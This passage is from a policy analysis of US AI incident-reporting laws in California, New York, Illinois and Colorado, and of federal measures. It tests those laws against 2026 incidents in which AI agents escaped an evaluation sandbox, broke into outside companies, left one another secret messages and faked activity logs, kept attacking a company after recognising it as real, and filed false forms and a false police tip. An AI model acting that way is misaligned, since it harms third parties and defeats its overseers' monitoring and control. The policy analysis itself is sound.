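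| Registration and cost share | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Can a federal standard replace the state report? | Yes | Yes, with a copy to DIGIT | Yes, if it also requires audits |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### One theft, three states

Suppose thieves have copied the weights of a frontier model that a large company sells nationwide. At 9:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company learns that the thieves used their copy to shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The evidence is clear, and the attack is over. The event meets the first trigger in all three states because the theft of a model's weights led to bodily injury.

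- **Monday, March 1, 9:00.** The 72 hours start in New York and Illinois, and the 15 days start in California.
- **Tuesday, March 2, 9:00.** If the stolen model still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to warn an appropriate authority by now. Each state requires notice to only one such authority, so a single call to the FBI might satisfy all three.
- **Thursday, March 4, 9:00.** Reports are due at DIGIT in New York, and at the emergency agency and the Attorney General's office in Illinois.
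- **Tuesday, March 16.** The report to Cal OES is due.

All three states require the same four items on their forms and define this type of incident the same way. The company could write one description on Wednesday, including why the event qualifies, and file the same text in each state. If it also filed with Cal OES on Thursday, it would not have to track a second deadline.

Suppose instead that on Monday the hospital only suspects that the attackers used the company's model, and the security team cannot confirm it until Friday. If Monday's facts support a reasonable belief, the New York and Illinois reports are due on Thursday, the day before the company is certain. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday, which would give it until March 20 to report. New York and Illinois might therefore have reports of the incident about two weeks before California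 does. If Friday's analysis showed that the attackers had used someone else's model, the company would have to correct its New York and Illinois reports. Neither state provides a procedure for withdrawing a report, but the company could file an amended one.

### Which duplicate reports are costly

A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation." Lawyers who advise technology companies use similar language. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, and Wiley calls New York's law another unique state standard.

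Other lawyers disagree. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. On incident reports, they have the better argument. A company has to investigate the hospital attack and have its lawyers review the findings whether it reports to one state or three, and sending the same text to two more states adds little work. The three deadlines don't conflict either, because a company that files in every state within 72 hours meets all of them. California's longer deadline loses most of its practical value for a company that operates in all three states. The burden also falls on few companies so far, although KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the number could grow quickly by 2030.

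Some of the duplication does burden developers. New York and Illinois require nearly the same registration details about owners and contacts, but on different renewal schedules, and each charges large developers to cover the cost of administering its law. Both states' duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so reporting to one state does not excuse a company from reporting to another. A large developer that failed to report the hospital attack anywhere could face fines of up to $3 million across the three states for a first violation, and up to $7 million if it had violated all three laws before.

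The states will duplicate work too, because three offices will analyze the same short description and none has to tell the others about it. If each state's anonymized annual summary eventually counts one model theft, readers will not be able to tell whether there was one theft or three, so the summaries are a poor basis for national figures.

Developers can send the same text to all three states only as long as the states keep the same triggers and form, and each state can change its own. If California's legislators adopted the wider definition that OpenAI proposed in August 2026, an intrusion into another company's confidential data could be reportable in California but not in New York or Illinois. If DIGIT required a follow-up report on causes, New York would have information that the other two states lacked. Either change could be an improvement, but developers would then have to assess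 each event under each state's law, and that legal analysis would cost them far more than filing the same text three times.

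## Colorado: a duty to report discrimination, repealed before it took effect

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois tied incident reports to deaths, injuries, property damage and deception by models. Colorado's legislators acted earlier, in 2024, and required reports of discrimination. If a store in Denver uses software that ranks job applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones, no frontier law requires a report, however many applicants are affected. Colorado's law would have required both the store and the software company to notify the state attorney general.

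No company ever had to report discrimination under Colorado's law. The state postponed the law, agreed in court not to enforce it, and replaced it in May 2026 with one that entitles rejected applicants to an explanation but doesn't require companies to report anything to the state.

### A report within 90 days, whatever the size of the harm

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), or SB 24-205, covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, *consequential decisions*, which are decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The reportable incident was *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors a person or group because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Discrimination against one person was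 enough, whereas catastrophic risk in the frontier laws means mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

Two kinds of company had to report, both without unreasonable delay and within 90 days at most:

- **Deployers**, the businesses that use a system, had to notify the attorney general after discovering that it had caused algorithmic discrimination.
- **Developers**, the companies that build or substantially modify a system, had to notify the attorney general and every deployer or other developer they knew to have it. Their 90 days started when their own testing showed that the system had caused discrimination or probably had, or when a deployer sent them a credible report of it.

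A 90-day reporting deadline would be far too long for a cyberattack, but discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions. The law had no computing or revenue threshold. A business with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from running a risk program and assessing the system's impact, but it still had to report discrimination.

Requiring reports from both deployers and developers had a practical advantage, because the Denver store knows whom it rejected, while the software company can compare results across all its customers and warn the others. The frontier laws do not require developers to warn customers this way. A weakness of the design was that a deployer had to tell the attorney general about discrimination but did not have to tell the developer.

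SB 24-205 also required deployers to review each system at least once a year to check that it was not causing discrimination. Without this requirement, many deployers would have had nothing to report because they would not have looked for discrimination.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a company that reported discrimination would be giving evidence to its potential opponent in court. The law reduced this risk in two ways. A company that complied with its duties, including the duty to report, would be presumed to have used reasonable care. A company that found and fixed a violation through its own testing would have a defense if it also followed a recognized risk management framework. Neither protection applied outside the attorney general's enforcement actions, so a rejected applicant suing under another law could still have used the company's admission.

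### The executive order and the lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. Attempts to amend it failed, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Colorado's law was the only state law the order mentioned, on the ground that it "may even force AI models to produce false results." An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. This one instead directed federal officials to put pressure on the states:

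- The US Attorney General was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. A memo on January 9, 2026, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, set it up.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. The list had to include any law that may compel companies to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution.
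- States on the list were to lose access to part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court, bringing six constitutional claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026). It argued under the First Amendment that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado would force the company to change its training data and system prompts to fit the state's views (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*).

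The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

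That argument is against the duty to prevent discrimination and hardly applies to the duty to report it. But both duties depended on Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination, so if a judge had struck down that definition, companies would have had no incidents to report.

Weiser chose not to fight over a law that legislators were already trying to replace. On the day the Justice Department joined, the parties jointly asked the court for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), describes Weiser's position as a promise not to enforce the original law over the summer. The court's order goes further and bars him from even opening an investigation into violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request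 for a preliminary injunction. The wording is not limited to violations by xAI.

### What survived and what went

Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, four days after the order. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9. Polis signed it on May 14. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), or SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions in nearly the same fields as the law it replaces, but drops legal services.

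| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's warning to other users of the system | Within 90 days, if the system had discriminated | Notice of material updates and changed limitations, within a reasonable time |
| Duty of reasonable care, impact assessments, yearly review | Yes | No |
| Notice to the consumer before the decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
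| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes, with the main reasons but no deadline | Within 30 days, describing the decision and the technology's role |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last deployment | Proof of compliance, for three years after the decision |

Discrimination remains illegal, and under the new law, courts divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination statutes. But the state will not get the early warning that the repealed duty to report would have provided. An applicant whom the Denver store rejects will learn that software influenced the decision, and she can ask for its name and version, the kinds of data it used and a human review. She will not learn how it ranked the other applicants.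 The store's records may show a pattern of discrimination, but the attorney general has no reason to ask for them until someone complains.

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to report to legislators in January 2028 and January 2029, but only on enforcement. He must count the actions he has filed and the companies he has given 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

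### One letter or two

Federal law already requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit. Under SB 26-189, a lender that sends the notice required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, where it applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act need not send a second one, provided the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The lender can add to the federal notice a short statement that automated technology influenced the decision and explain how to find out more. Federal rules generally give a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application, and Colorado gives it 30 days from the decision, so a notice that meets the federal deadline will also meet Colorado's.

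Employers have no such provision. If an employer rejects someone partly because of an outside company's background report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices about that report. Colorado will also require an explanation if software influenced the decision. The act does not prevent an employer from combining the notices and the explanation in one letter, but the employer must determine whether that letter satisfies both laws. Most rejected applicants get no explanation under federal law, so Colorado's requirement does not duplicate a federal one for them.

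The attorney general can address such overlaps in rules he must adopt by January 1, 2027. His office published a draft on August 11, 2026, that spells out what employers must tell a rejected applicant and asks the public to choose between two tests for when a tool is covered (Fisher Phillips, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, 2026). Some of the most common recruiting software could be covered or not, depending on the test. Technology and banking groups complained in October about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

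### Whether federal agencies learn of these harms

No general federal law requires a company to tell an agency that its software has discriminated. Federal agencies mostly learn of discrimination from individual complaints. A rejected applicant can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but she must first suspect that something was wrong. Colorado's letters could help a little, since an applicant who knows that software scored her is more likely to ask questions.

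Mortgage lending is the main exception. Larger lenders report the outcome of each application along with the applicant's race and sex, and a 2015 federal rule added the result of any automated underwriting system they used. Regulators can therefore look for disparities without waiting for a complaint or for a lender to report itself. The federal government has no comparable record of individual hiring or rental decisions.

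The reporting standard that the executive order asked the FCC to consider might not fill the gap. It would apply to "AI models," while discrimination usually happens at the businesses that use them. The order also treats Colorado's concern with differential impact as a source of bias, so a federal agency following it would be unlikely to ask for reports of differential impact.

### Did Washington kill the law?

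The timing suggests that federal pressure influenced the repeal. The president had singled out the law, and Colorado replaced it within three weeks of his Justice Department going to court against it. The replacement also lacks the term "algorithmic discrimination" and the diversity exemption that the department had attacked.

But Colorado's own objections came first. Polis had asked for changes in 2024, and legislators had postponed the law four months before the executive order. Before xAI sued, a state policy work group had also proposed a framework with three-year records and a single combined notice for credit decisions, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Both ideas are in the final act. Senator Rodriguez, a lead sponsor of the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. Business groups had their own reasons to resist, since the old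 law's duties would have cost companies money regardless of the White House's position. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), counts the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments among that law's most controversial parts.

Federal pressure probably mattered most as a safeguard in case legislators failed to amend the law. Earlier attempts had failed, and if the May attempt had failed too, the law would have taken effect on June 30, but the court order would have kept Weiser from enforcing it. It seems that Colorado's own politics decided what would replace the law, and that the lawsuit made it safe to stop defending the old one. Legislators seem to have dropped the reports to the attorney general as a side effect of removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which left no defined event for companies to report.

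The federal campaign continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new July 2026 federal proposal on state AI laws still mentioned the Colorado ban.

### The lawsuits still open

*xAI v. Weiser* was still pending in mid-November 2026, with no injunction motion on the docket. The April order gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of Colorado's rules to file such a motion. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12, and the judge would then need time to decide. SB 26-189 would take effect on January 1, but the attorney general could not act on violations from its first weeks, or perhaps months, unless the court changed its order.

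The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for a binding delay of at least twelve months. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber objects that Weiser's office has only stated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations," a position he could later abandon. For now, the order in xAI's case protects companies more firmly than that statement does, although nobody knows how long the order will last.

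xAI has also sued Minnesota, over a law that bans "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Minnesota fought the case and won the first round. On September 4, 2026, the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed.

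Lawyers at Jenner & Block wrote that the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado could encourage challenges to other state AI laws (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The department's equal protection argument would be of little use against the frontier laws, which define incidents without reference to race or sex. xAI's claim that Colorado would make it redesign its models also applies poorly to those laws, since a developer can report a stolen model without changing it. A company challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act would more likely argue that the state is compelling it to speak, the objection that the executive order told the Commerce Department to look for. Neither the Colorado case nor the Minnesota one has settled whether that argument would defeat a requirement to report confidentially to a state office.

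## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, tested against the law

No real incident ever tested Colorado's duty to report discrimination, but several tested California's frontier law in its first year. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least four outside companies, sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department and gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. None of these events clearly required a report to the state. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but they define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the result would be the same under them.

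### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran them without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

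Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, told law enforcement and published an account on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21. OpenAI credits its own security team with the discovery, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI dates its detection three days after that post, so the post may well have prompted its search.

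OpenAI's technical report lists earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The company accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

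KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them. One was the European AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

### Anthropic's models on other people's systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company. The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

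- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
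- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic told Irregular and tried to reach all three companies on July 27, then published its account on July 30. The two companies it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, also in a test built by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

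The visa applications and the police tip became public in October. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one application reached the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August, and that officials had processed none of them. The agents turned to the live site after a practice environment failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026).

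On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip on a police site about unsolved murders, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information. Anthropic had asked the model to make up sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and no detective had received it. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

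| Event | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When the victim heard from the developer | When the developer went public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Three companies | From April | July 24 | July 27, with one still out of reach on July 30 | July 30 |
| Visa applications | May and August | By early October | Early October | October 9 |
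| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 |

### Three triggers that fail for lack of harm

No public account of these events mentions a death or an injury, so they don't meet the triggers for access to a model's weights or for loss of control. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

Because nobody was hurt, the injury condition is not met, and state officials do not have to decide whether the incidents were a loss of control. OpenAI's agents had left the environment meant to hold them and were acting inside another company, which is loss of control in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, since Claude went through a path that people had left open by mistake. Yet Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after it had worked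 out that the company was real.

The same conduct could have been reportable if the victim had been different. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, the developer would have had to report it. The identity of the victim is a poor measure of how badly a developer has lost control of its agents.

### The deception trigger, clause by clause

Only the fourth trigger can apply without physical harm. For the Hugging Face breach, its clauses come out as follows.

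1. **The model used deceptive techniques.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary. Faking a log is deception on almost any definition.
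2. **It did so against its developer, to subvert controls or monitoring.** False logs mislead whoever monitors the agents, and here that was OpenAI. The company could answer that the agents got out by exploiting software flaws, and that deceiving OpenAI played no part in the escape. That answer works better for the escape than for the monitoring.
3. **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** The test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion should not apply. Some of the May activity took place in training runs, which are not evaluations at all.
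4. **The manner demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** This clause decides the case.

The breach arguably satisfies the last clause. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and one that evades its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, which OpenAI called an unprecedented cyber incident.

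But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident. Arnold and Llerena think a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of that. They add that greater hacking ability alone cannot be enough, because most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of what agents do.

The statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If the baseline is the developer's own earlier estimate, a company that had already rated its model as dangerous could claim that the breach taught it nothing new, while a company that had underestimated its model's danger would have to report. A lawyer could argue either way on whether OpenAI had to report. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators on August 10 that the breach did not meet the threshold, but METR and Redwood had not yet published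 their findings about the logs.

Anthropic's three intrusions do not meet the trigger's earlier clause, which counts only deception of the developer. The malicious package deceived outsiders, and Anthropic wrote in a September assessment that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions." That finding is the company's own, though in July it was discussing an outside review with METR.

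In an experiment on the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic researchers also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This behavior seems at least as relevant to catastrophic risk as a falsified log, but the fourth trigger does not cover it because the model did not lie to anyone at Anthropic.

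The false tip was also deceptive, but it deceived the police. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, and if Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, none of the triggers could apply to it. The visa applications are an example of what Anthropic calls "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Working around a restriction might subvert a control, but no published fact suggests that the agents concealed it from Anthropic, and 20 incomplete forms pose no plausible risk of mass death.

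### What officials and companies have said about a report

No company has said publicly whether it filed a report with Cal OES on any of these events. That proves little, because the reports are exempt from the public records law and Cal OES would not normally announce that it had received one.

Cal OES has taken a public position only on the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico for the view that California's rules covered neither that breach nor the similar ones Anthropic and Meta disclosed. OpenAI's request that the state widen the law suggests that the company agrees.

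Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has not claimed that OpenAI's breach was reportable under that law. He told KQED that the law was still strong but his work was unfinished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under other statutes. Anthropic's July account mentions notices to Irregular, the three companies and the team behind the public registry where Claude published its package, but none to a state office.

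If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. By then OpenAI had been publishing updates for two weeks, so the report would have given Cal OES only the date and a short description, both already public.

### Securities, data breach and consumer protection law

Other laws apply to AI companies as they do to any business. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), reviews the main ones and finds no general duty to disclose a model's dangerous behavior before it has caused concrete harm.

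**The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).** A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time of the incidents. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed registration papers for a share sale that fall. Meta is publicly traded, so it would have had to consider the rule for its own incidents.

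Even if OpenAI were publicly listed, it might have had nothing to file with the SEC. The SEC's definition concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so the Philadelphia tip and the visa forms fall outside it. OpenAI's agents compromised its research network, but the company reports no effect on customer data or products, which makes the event less likely to matter to investors. The four-day filing deadline also starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, so a slow decision can delay disclosure, much as a slow risk team can under SB 53.

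Data breach laws in all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmark material, along with internal credentials, one database and some source code. Little of that resembles the Social Security and bank account numbers that these laws mainly protect. Anthropic has not said what was in the several hundred rows that Opus 4.7 reached.

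Any duty to notify consumers would fall mainly on the company that held the data. Two of the companies whose systems Claude entered had not noticed, so they could not have notified anyone until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic knew about the breaches, but the breach laws would not have required it to tell a state regulator.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safeguards and concealment of known security weaknesses, but this power does not require a company to report an incident. On July 28, OpenAI said that its review had so far found no other activity of the severity or scale of the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reported that Reuters later tied the company to a previously undisclosed case in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Whether that case contradicts the July statement depends on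 how severe it was and what OpenAI knew by then. A company that had published nothing would have given the FTC far less to examine, so this power alone can make silence look safer than partial disclosure.

### A report without an investigation

LaRoche objects that the state laws require a report but no investigation or preservation of evidence. That would be true even if every one of these events had been reportable. The 2026 incidents support his objection, because most of what the public knows about them comes from records and inquiries that the companies chose to provide.

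Anthropic could find an April intrusion in July because it generally stores the records of its benchmark tests. No state frontier law requires developers to keep such records. If Anthropic had deleted them after a month, the first intrusions might never have been discovered, since the victims it managed to contact had not detected them. OpenAI also chose to preserve the storage of the server it took offline on July 5.

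OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the two groups agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the resulting report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures."

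Other rules partly fill the gap. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. But a company is least likely to expect a lawsuit over an incident that no outsider knows about, which is when the evidence matters most. New York's DIGIT could write rules on information gathered after an incident. California passed two bills on AI audits in August, but neither requires a developer to undergo one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

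### How many reports would a lower threshold bring?

Cal OES has defended California's high threshold, and one argument for it is that a lower one would overwhelm the office with trivial notices. Industry had its own reasons to want a narrow law, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill before it passed.

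The October disclosures give the argument some support. Philadelphia's tip site had already marked the false tip as spam, and the State Department had processed none of the 20 applications. A law that made every unintended action on an outside website reportable would produce many notices of incidents like these, and an emergency office could do nothing useful with most of them.

The argument is much weaker for break-ins. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Its later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four. If each incident required one report, an office would have received four from Anthropic in about half a year. Bonta's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI would mean more reports, but still only a few a week.

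The definition OpenAI proposed in August, which centers on intrusions into another organization's confidential information, could serve as a middle threshold. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, and the intrusions by Claude very probably would too. The visa forms and the police tip would not, since anyone may fill in a public form.

OpenAI's definition would still not have covered the company's early warnings, because the damage they revealed in June and early July was to OpenAI's own systems. Those warnings were the last chance to prevent the attack. If a loss of control inside the company had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline from the June 27 alert would have expired on June 30, more than a week before the agents reached the internet again. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

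An early report might have changed little by itself, since none of the three states could have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation. But preparing one might have helped inside the company. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages to one another was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Someone would have had to explain the alert to those leaders, or to the company's lawyers, before filing a report.

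The other argument for a high threshold is that each report adds to a company's legal exposure. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this. Bonta sued after the company had published a detailed technical account, and the four items on California's form would have added almost nothing to that account. Another company might still conclude from the lawsuit that it should disclose less.

Exposure is a greater worry when nobody outside the company knows what happened, as with the intrusions by Claude, but that is also when a report is most useful. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a law limited to mass harm, the government learns only about events it would have heard of anyway. They suggest letting companies combine incidents into anonymous periodic reports, which would reduce the exposure without hiding the events.

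Voluntary disclosure worked in 2026, but it started with a victim that could detect the attack. Hugging Face published first, OpenAI then explained its part, and Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had done so. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, these disclosures might never have begun. On September 18, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to expand incident reporting. Moses noted that the recommendations were not yet public on the day they were due.

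## The federal reporting channel and its own definition of an incident

The 2026 incidents also led federal officials to ask for reports. Congress has passed no law requiring them, so the White House and its agencies have relied on a signed pledge, a public warning and a guidance document, on top of an earlier executive order. None of these legally requires an AI company to report anything. But the guidance defines an incident very differently from the state laws, and a company that follows only the federal definition could break state law.

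### What the White House has asked for

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026. It gives federal officials up to a month to check a leading model for national security dangers before its public release, and participation is voluntary for companies, according to Newsday (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI did not plan to release the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, so the order, which concerns models headed for public release, might never have applied to it.

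On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or "SI", is the administration's term for AI. The companies' commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the Accord. It took its first action in response to visa applications that an Anthropic model sent to the State Department (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It did not cite a law, and "immediately" could be counted from the event, its detection or the end of an investigation.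 Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on October 15.

That meeting gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, the job of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), or until February 12, 2027. In mid-November Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with the companies.

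The Accord has firmer dates. On December 3 the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to settle minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Board reviews are also due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor might find incidents that a company had missed, but none of these dates is a deadline for reporting an incident.

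| Federal measure | What it asks of companies | Whom it legally binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Early access to new models | Federal agencies |
| Accord, September 29 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody |
| Task force demand, October | Immediate disclosure of incidents | Nobody |
| Agency guidance, October 16 | Ten practices, including notice to the government | Nobody |

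Trump has called the Accord "morally binding." Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding, which better describes its legal effect. The Accord could still have indirect legal consequences for companies that sign it or make public promises. For example, if a company falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force.

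### What counts as a control incident

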